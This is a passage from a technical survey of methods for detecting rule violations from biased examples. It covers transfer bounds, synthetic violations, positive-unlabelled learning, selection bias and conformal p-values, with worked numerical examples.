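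### When biased violations give the right rule

Known violations can be useful even when future ones look different. In the example, the density of N(m, 1) divided by that of N(0, 1) is exp(mx − m²/2), which increases with x for every positive m. The best rule with a 5% tolerance is therefore to reject everything above 1.645, whatever the value of m. This means a learner that has only seen violations centred at 6 can find the best rule for violations centred at 2.

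Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) generalize this in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*. Under mild conditions, known violations from V lead to the best rule for W when the best rejection region for V is also the best rejection region for W at some cut-off. This can hold even when V and W are very different distributions, but it fails if W is on the opposite side of the acceptable examples from V.

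It can also fail wherever V has no probability. If future violations occur in a region that contains no known ones, accepting and rejecting that region look equally good under V. Kalan and Kpotufe partly address this by considering only rules that reject everything outside the support of Q. That requires knowing the support, which the methods for acceptable examples try to estimate.

They also prove a limit on how fast any method can learn. Let m be the number of known violations from V, t the number from W, and D the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are. In the worst case, the rate of false acceptance exceeds the best achievable rate by at least a constant times the smaller of

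Δ + (D/m)^(1/(2k)) and (D/t)^(1/2).

Δ is an upper bound on how much worse the best rule for V can be when violations come from W. The exponent k ≥ 1 is large when few known violations fall near the boundary that matters. Halving the term with m takes 4 times as many known violations if k = 1, and 64 times as many if k = 3. Adding known violations does not reduce Δ. When W is N(−2, 1) and V is N(2, 1), Δ is about 0.64.

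Kalan and Kpotufe give a procedure that nearly achieves this limit without knowing Δ or k. It fits one rule to the violations from V and another to those from W, then uses the first unless it does clearly worse than the second on the sample from W. A learner whose violations all come from V cannot make this comparison. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) works towards a version that is practical to compute.

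### Mixing known and synthetic violations

Without a sample from W, the learner needs another basis for rejecting regions where it has no data. Lau and colleagues provide one by adding synthetic violations, drawn uniformly from the feature space, to the known ones. They do this to address the exploding density ratio in the earlier blood-pressure example.

Suppose acceptable examples follow N(0, 1) and known violations N(4, 1). The ratio of their densities is

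h(x)/v(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

With a threshold of 1, the rule accepts everything below 2. At x = −4, the ratio favors acceptance by a factor of e²⁴, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, even though only about 3 in 100,000 acceptable examples have values that low.

Now let half of the violation class be uniform on the interval from −10 to 10, where its density is 0.05. The ratio becomes

h(x)/(0.5v(x) + 0.025).

The denominator can no longer approach zero inside the interval. At x = −4 the ratio drops to 0.005, and the accepted set at threshold 1 is about [−2.35, 2.01]. The rule still rejects 98% of violations of the known kind, and false rejections rise only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

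A much smaller share of synthetic violations would also close the set. If they made up 1% of the violation class, the left boundary would be at about −3.66. The synthetic violations have no effect outside the interval, so Lau and colleagues use a separate rule to reject any value beyond the range seen in training. They never needed it in their experiments.

Their other reason for adding synthetic violations concerns what a network can learn. Let s be the share of acceptable behavior, and let g be the density of the whole violation class. The ideal score at x is

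(s h(x) − (1 − s)g(x)) / (s h(x) + (1 − s)g(x)).

If acceptable examples and known violations occupy neighbouring regions that touch without overlapping, this score jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, so any continuous function must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere nearby. Adding a uniform part to g makes the score continuous if h and v are continuous. The jump removes the authors' guarantee, but it does not show that learning must fail, because a classifier only has to get the sign right.

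With the synthetic violations, they prove that a suitable ReLU network approaches the best rule for telling acceptable examples from the mixed violation class. The excess risk, the extra probability of a mistake, is at most of order

((log N)⁴/N)^(α(q + 1)/(d + α(q + 2))).

In this formula, α measures the smoothness of the ideal score, and q is larger when fewer points are nearly undecided. N is the size of the smallest of the three samples: acceptable examples, known violations and synthetic violations. With a million acceptable examples, a million synthetic violations and 20 known ones, N is 20.

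The fraction (log N)⁴/N is then about 4, so unless the unspecified constant is small, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. The fraction falls below 1 only when there are more than about 5,500 known violations. The bound also shrinks slowly when there are many features. With α = q = 1 and 119 features, halving it takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as much data in the smallest sample, ignoring logarithms.

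This is an upper bound, so a network may do much better. The proof also multiplies each sample's contribution by its weight in training, so a learner could give 20 known violations less weight. This would reduce how much they loosen the bound, but also how much they influence the rule. The more important limitation is that W does not appear in the theorem, which guarantees convergence to the best rule for a mixture the learner chose, however different future violations are.

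### Results on new kinds of violation

Lau and colleagues tested the idea on network attacks, two medical data sets, photographs of manufactured goods and harmful text. They usually added as many synthetic violations as there were real training examples. On the network data, an ordinary classifier obtained these AUPR scores:

| Attack | Random ranking | Known violations only | Known and synthetic |
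|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

Adding synthetic violations greatly improved the classifier's performance on denial-of-service and probe attacks, where it had done worse than chance. Its score on the known attack fell, though the three runs behind the 0.486 figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.146.

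The paper is inconsistent about which attack was known. Its description of the experiment and its appendix name remote access, while its tables and discussion of results name privilege escalation. Privilege escalation is probably correct, because according to the appendix the known attack was the one with the fewest training examples, and privilege escalation is by far the rarest attack in the test data. The classifier's score on privilege escalation, 87 times the chance level, also suggests that it had trained on this attack.

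Across all five data sets, synthetic violations improved the classifier on 19 of 24 unknown categories and 5 of 7 known ones. Fourteen of the unknown categories come from the photographs of manufactured goods, where many scores were already close to 1.

The benefit also depended on the method. Deep SAD improved on only 9 of the 24 unknown categories. It had little room to improve on the network data, where it already scored 0.899 on denial of service and 0.871 on probes without synthetic violations, above the classifier's best. But it scored only 0.058 on the known attack. These results fit the view of Görnitz and colleagues that a method built around acceptable examples handles new violations better, but they also show that such a method can make poor use of known ones.

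One could also accept a point only if a level set and a classifier both accept it. The accepted region is bounded whenever the level set is, and its false-acceptance rate is no higher than that of either rule alone. Its false-rejection rate is at most the sum of their false-rejection rates. Lau and colleagues instead multiplied the scores of three one-class methods by those of three classifiers, and all nine combinations performed at chance level. They suspect that the scores were too different in kind to combine. Thresholding each score separately would avoid that problem, but they did not test this.

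### What uniform points can do in many dimensions

Points sampled uniformly cannot fill a high-dimensional space. Cutting each side of a 119-dimensional cube in half gives about 7 × 10³⁵ cells, so even a billion points would leave nearly all of them empty. Yet Lau and colleagues found that adding one synthetic violation per thousand real examples, about 70 in total, raised the score on denial of service from 0.345 to 0.744 and on probes from 0.180 to 0.651. Adding 20 times as many synthetic violations as real examples gave 0.763 on denial of service and 0.503 on probes.

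The number of points needed to show that an accepted region is too large depends on the share of the space it fills. If that share is p, then n uniform points all miss the region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The widest-margin rule from the disc example accepts 65% of the box in any number of dimensions, so about 13 of 20 uniform points would fall inside the region. A few points are therefore enough to show that such a rule accepts far too much, which probably explains much of the improvement from the first 70.

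A region can also be far too large and still fill a tiny share of the box. For example, the earlier rule that checks only five of 100 features accepts about 0.005% of the box. With 10,000 uniform points, there is a 59% chance that none falls inside the region, in which case the training data contain no evidence against the rule.

Finding a tight boundary is even harder. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, 100,000 uniformly sampled points would almost certainly all fall outside both the unit ball and a ball of twice its radius, so they would hardly help a learner choose between the two. The position of the boundary then depends mostly on how the network generalizes.

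Synthetic points can be made plausible. For categorical features, Lau and colleagues draw a valid category instead of a fraction, which avoids filling the cube with impossible records. They acknowledge that real violations are probably more concentrated than uniformly sampled ones. Their networks usually separated synthetic and known violations from acceptable data perfectly in validation, but still performed poorly on unknown kinds of harmful text.

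### Why tests on known violations mislead

A test on held-out known violations estimates the false-acceptance rate only under V, and the estimate is imprecise when there are few violations. If a rule rejects all of 20 held-out violations, its false-acceptance rate under V could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Choosing a method's settings by its score on known violations can make it worse at detecting unknown ones. In the network experiment, Lau and colleagues tried several amounts of synthetic violations. Using none gave the best detection of the known attack but the worst detection of each of the three unknown attacks. Choosing by the known attack's score would also have favored a deeper network, which raised that score from 0.486 to 0.560 but lowered the score on probes from 0.649 to 0.337.

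Using a detector to find more violations does not necessarily correct the bias. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) simulated an auditor who reviews 100 entries in a synthetic ledger containing eight types of anomaly. After every 25 reviews, they retrained Deep SAD on the auditor's labels. On average over three runs, the auditor found 68.3 anomalies, compared with 40.0 in the first 100 entries of the original ranking. But the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, and retraining without the labels raised it to 3.3. In one run, 60 of the 71 anomalies were of a single type. Four of the eight types never appeared among the reviewed entries in any run.

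A better test keeps whole types of violation out of training, as Görnitz and colleagues and Ye and colleagues did, and reports the result for each type separately. This shows how a method handles at least some unfamiliar violations. But the test requires several distinct types, so a learner whose known violations all resemble one another can't use it.

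## Unlabelled data and biased negatives

A system in use produces unlabelled records that mix acceptable behavior with violations. The violations come from W, in the kinds and proportions that actually occur, so a learner that has the records doesn't have to guess W from a few similar examples.

### Measuring false acceptance without labels

Let U be the distribution of unlabelled behavior and π the share of it that is acceptable. If the acceptable part follows the same distribution Q as the labelled examples, then for any region S

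U(S) = πQ(S) + (1 − π)W(S),

and therefore

(1 − π)W(S) = U(S) − πQ(S).

The left side is the amount of violation that a rule accepting S lets through. A learner who knows π can estimate everything on the right from acceptable and unlabelled examples. Adding the false rejections gives the total probability of a mistake, called the PU risk:

R(S) = π[1 − Q(S)] + U(S) − πQ(S).

Suppose 70% of the unlabelled behavior is acceptable, and a rule accepts 95% of held-out acceptable examples and 72% of held-out unlabelled ones. The accepted violations then make up 0.72 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.055 of all behavior. Since violations are 30% of behavior, the false-acceptance rate is about 18%, which could not have been estimated from acceptable examples alone. Wrongly rejected acceptable behavior makes up another 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the total risk is 0.035 + 0.055 = 0.09.

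Hsieh and colleagues credit du Plessis and colleagues with the idea of training classifiers on this identity, using a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes. The subtraction causes trouble when a flexible network is trained on the same data used to estimate its risk. In the extreme case, the network memorizes the labelled acceptable examples and rejects every unlabelled one. On the training data, Q(S) is then 1 and U(S) is 0, so the estimated risk is −0.7, even though risk can't be negative. On new data, the network rejects almost everything, so its true risk is about 0.7.

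Kiryo and colleagues proposed the usual remedy in 2017, which replaces U(S) − πQ(S) with zero whenever the estimate is negative. When the estimate falls too far below zero, a training step pushes it back up. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, take the absolute value instead. In the memorizing case this gives an estimated risk of 0.7, which directly penalizes that solution during training. They found this method about as accurate as the earlier correction, or slightly more so, and simpler to optimize.

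### Detectors that adapt to the violations

Minimizing the PU risk requires π. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, avoid this by fixing the false-rejection rate at some α, as El-Yaniv and Nisenson do. Every candidate region then has Q(S) = 1 − α, and the identity becomes

U(S) = π(1 − α) + (1 − π)W(S).

The first term is the same for all candidates, so the region that accepts the least unlabelled behavior also accepts the fewest violations. The learner can train an ordinary classifier to separate acceptable examples from unlabelled ones, subject to the limit α, even if most of the unlabelled ones are acceptable. The densities show the same thing. If u is the density of U, then

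u(x)/h(x) = π + (1 − π) w(x)/h(x),

so ranking points by u/h gives the same order as ranking them by w/h, provided that some of the unlabelled behavior consists of violations.

In an earlier example, acceptable behavior followed N(0, 1), and a rule fitted to known violations from N(2, 1) caught about 0.01% of the violations from N(−2, 1). Suppose the learner also has a large unlabelled sample, 10% of which comes from N(−2, 1) and the rest from acceptable behavior. The ratio u/h is then 0.9 + 0.1 exp(−2x − 2), which grows as x falls. If the learner is allowed to reject 5% of acceptable behavior, it rejects everything below −1.645 and catches 64% of the violations from N(−2, 1) without labels for any of them.

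Unlabelled data can also expose violations in the middle of acceptable behavior, where a level set always accepts. Suppose the violations follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, like a fraud that repeats almost the same payment. No single payment looks odd, but the unlabelled data contain more of them than acceptable behavior would produce. The best rule with a 5% tolerance rejects values within 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of the violations. Concentrated violations were the hardest kind to exclude earlier, when they were hidden among the supposedly acceptable examples, but they are easier to find than spread-out ones when the learner has a clean acceptable sample for comparison.

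The method approaches the best possible rule whatever W is, whereas a level set is best only if violations follow the reference distribution. However, the method needs more data when violations are rarer. Blanchard and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee bounds the excess rate of false acceptance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − π) and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample sizes. If violations fall from 10% of the unlabelled data to 1%, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as many labelled and unlabelled examples.

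Their experiments show this dependence. On 18 public data sets, they compared a kernel density estimate fitted to acceptable examples with the ratio of two such estimates, one for the unlabelled data and one for the acceptable examples. The score was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random violation as more suspicious than a random acceptable point. The estimate from acceptable examples alone scored 0.793 on a data set called heart and 0.761 on one called waveform. The next table gives the ratio's scores.

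| Violations in the unlabelled data | Data sets where the ratio did better | AUC on heart | AUC on waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 of 18 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| 20% | 8 of 18 | 0.690 | 0.839 |
| 10% | 7 of 18 | 0.593 | 0.801 |
| None | 3 of 18 | 0.506 | 0.487 |

At 10%, the smallest data sets had fewer than ten violations in the unlabelled sample, so the results do not contradict a theorem about large samples. But they mean that a small unlabelled sample with few violations can be worse than having no unlabelled sample. With no violations, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions.

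### What the data reveal about the share of violations

Knowing the false-acceptance rate, as opposed to minimizing it, still requires π. Since U(S) is at least πQ(S), every region gives an upper limit on π:

π ≤ U(S)/Q(S).

In the numerical case above, the accepted region gives π ≤ 0.72/0.95 = 0.76, so at least 24% of the unlabelled behavior consists of violations. A region with fewer violations gives a tighter limit. If some region holds 10% of the acceptable examples and 7% of the unlabelled ones, π is at most 0.70. Very small regions would be ideal but hold too few examples for reliable estimates, so Blanchard and colleagues add margins for sampling error and take the tightest limit over all regions in a class.

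Even infinite data would not determine π completely. A mixture of 70% acceptable behavior and 30% violations looks exactly like a mixture of 60% and 40% in which a quarter of the violations have the same distribution as acceptable behavior. The data can reveal only the smallest share of violations that explains the difference between U and Q. Blanchard and colleagues give an estimate that converges to this share, but prove that no estimate converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. They also prove that, outside finite feature spaces, no procedure gives a useful upper limit on the share that holds for every distribution, because violations can be arbitrarily hard to tell from acceptable behavior. Data can therefore show that violations occur, but showing that they are rare requires further assumptions.

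In the numerical case, the false-acceptance rate is 18% if π is 0.70, but 3% if π is 0.75 and 29% if π is 0.65. Because the rate falls as π rises, an upper limit on π gives only a lower limit on the rate, which is less useful for safety than an upper limit. To get an upper limit on the rate, someone has to find π in another way, for example by checking a random sample of the unlabelled records by hand.

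### Learning from biased negatives as well

The learner in this problem also has a few known violations. The method of Hsieh and colleagues uses all three kinds of data and fits the problem more closely than any other discussed so far. They divide behavior into three parts: acceptable behavior with share π, violations of the known kind with share κ (the paper's ρ), and all other violations with the remaining share. If N is the distribution of the other violations, the risk is

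R(S) = π[1 − Q(S)] + κV(S) + (1 − π − κ)N(S).

The labelled examples supply the first two terms. The third has to come from the unlabelled data, since

(1 − π − κ)N(S) = U(S) − πQ(S) − κV(S).

Suppose that in the numerical case a third of the violations are of the known kind, so κ = 0.1, and the rule accepts 2% of those. The violations of other kinds that it accepts then make up 0.72 − 0.665 − 0.002 = 0.053 of all behavior. Violations of other kinds make up 20% of all behavior, so the rule accepts about 27% of them. Testing only on known violations would have suggested a false-acceptance rate of 2%.

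Hsieh and colleagues do not subtract in this way during training. They use weights, in two steps:

1. Estimate p(x), the probability that behavior with features x is either acceptable or a violation of the known kind. To do so, they train a PU classifier that treats both groups of labelled examples as a single class and compares it with the unlabelled data.
2. Train the final classifier on all three samples. Acceptable examples count as acceptable and known violations as violations. An unlabelled example counts as a violation with weight 1 − p(x), so one with p(x) = 0.1 has weight 0.9.

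The second step leaves out unlabelled examples for which p(x) exceeds a threshold η. It replaces them with labelled examples from both groups in the same region, counted as violations with the small extra weight (1 − p(x))/p(x). Hsieh and colleagues did this because they observed that a very flexible network eventually classifies even lightly weighted unlabelled examples as violations, which would make it reject acceptable behavior.

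In the disc example, the known violations lie near (2, 0). Suppose the unlabelled data also contain violations near (−3, 0). No labelled example is close to them, so p(x) is near zero and each one counts as a violation with almost full weight. A flexible classifier then learns to reject that area too.

The error bound has one part that shrinks as the three samples grow and another that does not. For a loss that never exceeds 1, the leftover part is

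2τ(√ζ + √(1 − ζ)/η),

where τ is the root-mean-square error of the estimated p(x), and ζ is the share of unlabelled behavior with an estimate of at most η. With τ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and ζ = 0.3, this is 0.44, nearly half of the largest possible loss. More data in the second step cannot reduce it, so the guarantee depends on the first step becoming accurate. That step is itself a PU problem, and it needs both π and κ. The theorem also assumes that the two steps use separate data. Most of the experiments reused the same data, and a check with separate data made little difference.

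In one experiment, photographs of cats, deer, dogs and horses from CIFAR-10 counted as acceptable and the other six classes counted as violations. The training data contained 1,000 acceptable examples, 10,000 unlabelled ones and, in some versions, 1,000 known violations from two of the six classes.

| Known violations | Share of test images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None, with Kiryo and colleagues' method | 23.78% |
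| None, with Hsieh and colleagues' method | 21.13% |
| Cars and trucks | 20.19% |
| Birds and frogs | 18.83% |

Birds and frogs helped more than cars and trucks, probably because they look more like mammals and are harder to classify without labels. The gain from cars and trucks is only about one standard deviation over the ten trials. Ye and colleagues found the opposite pattern without unlabelled data, where known violations close to acceptable behavior most harmed detection of other kinds. The unlabelled images here included all six kinds of violation, which would have made the classifier less likely to accept the four it had no labels for. But the paper does not report error rates for each class, so the overall rate could hide a loss on one of them.

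A text experiment gives better evidence that the unlabelled data made the difference. Posts from some newsgroups counted as acceptable, and violations came from three other topic groups: science, society and general debate. Hsieh and colleagues compared their method with an SVM trained only on acceptable examples and known violations. Each method used 1,600 examples in total. When the known violations covered only science, the method with unlabelled data misclassified 13.1% of posts and the SVM 19.7%. When the known violations covered all three groups, though unevenly, the error rates were 14.0% and 13.7%. In this experiment, unlabelled data reduced errors only when whole kinds of violation were missing from the labels.

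Errors of 20% in κ rarely made the method noticeably worse. Hsieh and colleagues did not test errors in π.

### Violations that change

The unlabelled data must come from the setting in which the system will operate, because they supply the information about W. Known violations can come from elsewhere. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a labelled class that may change arbitrarily while the unlabelled class stays fixed. Their main example is spam, since spammers adapt quickly and ordinary email changes slowly. In this report's terms, the labelled class is violations, which follow V in the old setting and W in the new one, and acceptable behavior follows Q in both.

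The learner needs known violations, unlabelled data from each setting, and the share of violations in each. Two subtractions then give both error rates, even if the violations in the old and new settings don't overlap at all. Suppose 40% of the old behavior consists of violations, and a rule accepts 60% of the old unlabelled data and 10% of the known violations. The rule therefore accepts (0.60 − 0.4 × 0.1)/0.6 = 93% of acceptable behavior. If 30% of behavior in the new setting consists of violations and the rule accepts 68% of all behavior there, its rate of false acceptance in that setting is (0.68 − 0.7 × 0.933)/0.3, or about 9%.

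One of Hammoudeh and Lowd's three methods trains a classifier directly on these nested subtractions. The other two first weight the old unlabelled examples by their probability of being acceptable, then use the weighted examples in place of a labelled acceptable sample from the new setting. In one test, deer and horses were acceptable, the known violations were cats and dogs, and the violations in the new setting were aeroplanes and cars. The best of the three methods misclassified 11.2% of the test images, compared with 47.5% for ordinary PU learning and 7.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels from the new setting.

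A harder test used spam from 2005 to filter email from 2007. The ordinary email had also changed, from mostly Enron company email to email from a university server, so the central assumption did not hold. The new methods misclassified 25% to 33% of messages, depending on the method and the share of spam in the old data, compared with about 41% for ordinary PU learning. A classifier trained on labelled 2007 email misclassified only 0.6%, so the new methods can still be much less accurate than a classifier trained on current labels when their assumption fails.

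The learner in this problem has an advantage because it already has acceptable examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if those examples represent Q in the new setting, the task reduces to ordinary PU learning with the new unlabelled data, and the old unlabelled data are unnecessary. Their method is therefore mainly useful when the acceptable examples are missing or untrustworthy. When both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without additional data or assumptions.

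### Violations that never occur in the unlabelled data

None of these methods can learn about a violation that is absent from the unlabelled data. Let B be a small region around (−3, 0) in the disc example, and suppose it contains no acceptable examples, no known violations and no unlabelled behavior. Then Q(B), V(B) and U(B) are all zero, so adding B to the accepted region changes neither the PU risk nor the three-part risk. Whether the classifier accepts B depends entirely on how it generalizes.

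A rule learned from unlabelled data may generalize badly to violations unlike those in the data. Suppose acceptable behavior follows N(0, 1), and 10% of the unlabelled data are violations that follow N(2, 1). The ratio of the unlabelled density u to the acceptable density h is u/h = 0.9 + 0.1 exp(2x − 2), which falls towards 0.9 as x decreases. The best rule that rejects at most 5% of acceptable behavior therefore accepts everything below 1.645, and it ranks a point at −6 as less suspicious than a typical acceptable one. Unlabelled data whose violations all lie on one side leave the region unbounded on the other, as known violations from the same side would.

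Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing a small proportion of uniform synthetic violations into unlabelled data that may contain few or no real ones. If real violations are plentiful, they outweigh the synthetic ones. If there are none, the method becomes a level-set estimate. In the example, if 1% of the unlabelled sample is uniform between −10 and 10, the accepted region becomes roughly −3.37 to 1.65, and the rule still catches 64% of the violations from N(2, 1). The region is now bounded, but its left boundary comes only from the uniform points, and a violation at −3 would still pass.

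Rare violations are likely to be absent from the unlabelled data. If a violation occurs once in 100,000 actions, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 unlabelled records contain no instance of it. It takes about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of at least one instance, and a single instance among so many records is little help in deciding where the boundary should be. The guarantees also apply to false acceptance averaged over W, so a kind of violation that makes up 1% of all violations can be accepted every time and raise the average by only one percentage point, however harmful it is.

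Collecting new unlabelled data can reveal a new kind of violation, but only after it has happened, perhaps many times. That may be acceptable for spam, where each failure does little harm, but it is much less satisfactory for a violation that must not happen even once.

### Acceptable examples chosen unevenly

The PU identity also requires the labelled acceptable examples to have the same distribution as acceptable behavior in the unlabelled data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this assumption "selected completely at random" and describes it as standard in the field. The assumption often fails because people label whatever is easy to find or judge.

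Let e(x) be the chance that an acceptable behavior with features x gets a label, and let c be its average over acceptable behavior. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that the density of the labelled examples is e(x)/c times the true density of acceptable behavior. Where e(x) is low, acceptable behavior is more common in the unlabelled data than one would estimate from the labelled examples, and a positive-unlabelled (PU) method counts the excess as violations.

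Suppose that 90% of the unlabelled behavior is acceptable and spread evenly over the unit disc, but all the labelled examples come from the right half. That half contains 45% of the unlabelled behavior, so the earlier formula gives π ≤ 0.45. The learner therefore estimates that at least 55% of behavior is violations, when the true figure is 10%. It then learns to reject the left half of the disc, and testing on held-out labelled examples will not reveal the mistake. A level set fitted to the same labels would also omit the left half, but here the unlabelled data appear to confirm the error. People would have to inspect some of the rejected behavior to discover it.

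If e(x) is low but not zero, weighting can correct the bias. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Bekker and colleagues and weights each labelled example in proportion to 1/e(x). If reviewers label half of all acceptable city driving but only a tenth of acceptable motorway driving, a motorway example counts five times as much as a city example. Without such weights, the paper's bound on the error of the estimated risk includes a term that does not disappear as the samples grow. However, e(x) is usually unknown, and estimating it requires further assumptions. When e(x) is close to zero, a small error in the estimate produces a large error in the weight.

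Their experiments used four kinds of vehicle from CIFAR-10 as the acceptable class. A recent PU method called Dist-PU classified 91.9% of test images correctly when the labels were spread evenly over the four kinds. When 72% of the labels went to one kind and only 3% to another, its accuracy fell to 84.5%. Weighting with estimated chances raised this to 87.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. With 86% of the labels on one kind, the weighting recovered just over a quarter of the loss. The paper also extends the weights to unevenly selected known violations, which raised the accuracy of Hsieh and colleagues' method from 84.5% to 85.7%.

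### How the methods compare in practice

Published comparisons of PU methods have been unreliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, point out that many papers choose their settings with a validation set that contains labelled negatives, which a PU learner does not have. They therefore tested 17 methods on four data sets and also tuned them without negatives, using the PU identity. For a rule that accepts S, the accuracy is

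2πQ(S) + [1 − U(S)] − π,

so the rule with the highest value of the first two terms is also the most accurate. In the first numerical case this gives 1.33 + 0.28 − 0.70 = 0.91, which matches the risk of 0.09. A similar score based on ranking does not require π at all. Either is a better basis for choosing settings than a test on known violations.

Some methods depended heavily on true labels, which they were not supposed to have. On one version of CIFAR-10, Holistic-PU reached 81.8% accuracy when its settings were chosen using true labels. When they were chosen using the PU identity instead, accuracy fell to 50.2%, which is chance level. The same change lowered the accuracy of Hsieh and colleagues' method, run without biased negatives, only from 87.3% to 86.5%.

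The benchmark also revealed a common mistake about π. Many experiments draw one large sample, label some of its acceptable members and treat the rest as the unlabelled data, which lowers the share of acceptable behavior in that data. If π is 0.7 and half of the acceptable examples get labels, the share in the remainder is 0.35/0.65, or 54%. In the first numerical case, the rule would accept about 60% of this remainder. A learner that still used π = 0.7 would estimate the accepted violations at 0.60 − 0.665, which is negative. Putting the labelled examples back into the unlabelled sample fixes the problem. On the same version of CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of du Plessis and colleagues' original method from 80.2% to 85.9%.

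After this correction, the original method was within about a point of the best result, which was 87.1% for Dist-PU. No method was best in every test. On a second version of CIFAR-10 with different classes, the corrected Dist-PU reached only 72.6%, while the best method reached 79.1%. The weighting method PUe, which corrects for selection bias, reached 77.9% on the first version, less than several methods without that correction. The benchmark's labels had no selection bias, so this result suggests that the correction may lower accuracy when it isn't needed, but doesn't show whether it helps when labels are biased. In the PUe paper's experiments, the weights made almost no difference when labels were even (91.8% against 91.9%).

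Wang and colleagues drew the unlabelled training data and the test data from the same classes. Their rankings therefore reflect how well methods recover kinds of violation already present in the unlabelled sample, and may not hold for new kinds.

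## What conformal methods guarantee

Most of the methods so far produce a score but no cut-off. Conformal methods choose a cut-off for any score. They guarantee a limit on false rejection, but not on false acceptance, from a finite number of examples and without assumptions about the shape of A or the density of Q.

### Ranking a new point among acceptable examples

Let s(x) be a score that is higher for more suspicious points. The learner fits it to some of the acceptable examples and holds back n others, X₁, …, Xₙ, as a calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new point x is

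p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the rule rejects x when p(x) ≤ α.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and a new acceptable behavior are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from Q are exchangeable. The proof is short:

1. The learner fixed the score without using any of these n + 1 points, so their scores are exchangeable too.
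2. If no two scores are equal, the new point is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest and so on. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).
3. A point with the rth highest score has a p-value of r/(n + 1), so the rule rejects it exactly when r ≤ α(n + 1).
4. At most α(n + 1) ranks satisfy this, so the probability of rejection is at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger and rejection less likely.

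With 99 calibration examples, the possible p-values are 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. For α = 0.05, the rule rejects a point when at most four calibration examples score at least as high, which puts the point among the top five of the hundred. An acceptable behavior has a 5% chance of being rejected. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value exceeds 0.05, so the rule never rejects anything.

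*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the scoring rule must not adapt to the calibration or test points while it scores them. Reusing the training examples for calibration can break the guarantee badly. The one-class SVM that memorized 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions gave them all low suspicion scores, so a cut-off based on those scores would reject almost every new acceptable behavior.

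### A valid rule that accepts most violations

The proof does not depend on violations or on the quality of the score. In the disc example, the widest-margin classifier ranks points by their first coordinate. With many calibration examples, the conformal cut-off is close to x = 0.81, because 5% of the disc lies to the right of that line. The rule accepts the entire unbounded half-plane to the left. Inside the box, it accepts about 57% of the unacceptable area, including every violation around (−3, 0).

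If the score is instead the distance from the center of the disc, the cut-off is about 0.97 and the rule accepts no violations. Both rules reject 5% of acceptable behavior, so checking the guarantee would not show which is better. A random number is also a valid score, but the resulting rule accepts 95% of violations as well as 95% of acceptable behavior.

A score can also be worse at detecting violations than a random number. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) reports simulations with 1,000 features in which six one-class models all tended to give violations less extreme scores than acceptable points. The p-values were valid, but tests based on these models had no power to detect the violations.

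### Calibrating on known violations instead

To limit false acceptance, one can reverse the roles. The learner holds back m known violations, Z₁, …, Zₘ, and computes

q(x) = (1 + number of known violations with s(Zⱼ) ≤ s(x)) / (m + 1).

The rule accepts x only when q(x) ≤ β, that is, when x looks less suspicious than nearly all the known violations. By the same proof, a violation that is exchangeable with them passes with probability at most β. With β = 0.05, 19 held-back violations are enough, and the rule then accepts only points that score below all of them.

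In the disc example, all 19 violations would have a first coordinate close to 2. Another violation from near (2, 0) has at most a 5% chance of scoring below them all, but a violation at (−3, 0) always scores below them, so the rule always accepts it. More violations from V would not help, because the guarantee covers violations from V and the system will encounter violations from W. Liang and colleagues also note that p-values calibrated on outliers are not provably valid unless the outliers are exchangeable too.

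A better score might exclude the violation at (−3, 0), as the distance from the centre does. That exclusion would depend on an assumption about A that calibration on V could not confirm.

### What the 5% is an average over

α limits the false-rejection rate averaged over both the new behavior and the random choice of calibration set. A developer has only one calibration set, and its false-rejection rate may be higher than α. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the fifth-highest calibration score. If scores are continuous, the false-rejection rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, whose mean is 5%. The rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets, above 8% for about 9% and above 10% for 2.5%. With 999 examples, it usually falls between 3.6% and 6.4%.

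*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) constructs adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the false-rejection rate is at most α for every α at once. The adjustment makes the p-values larger. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives a formula for one version of the adjustment. By that formula, with 99 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.046, so rejection at the 5% level is barely possible.

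A learner who needs only one cut-off can do a little better by rejecting only points that score above the second-highest calibration example. This keeps the false-rejection rate below 5% for 96% of calibration sets. The average rate is 2%, so the rule will usually miss more violations than one that rejects 5% of acceptable points.

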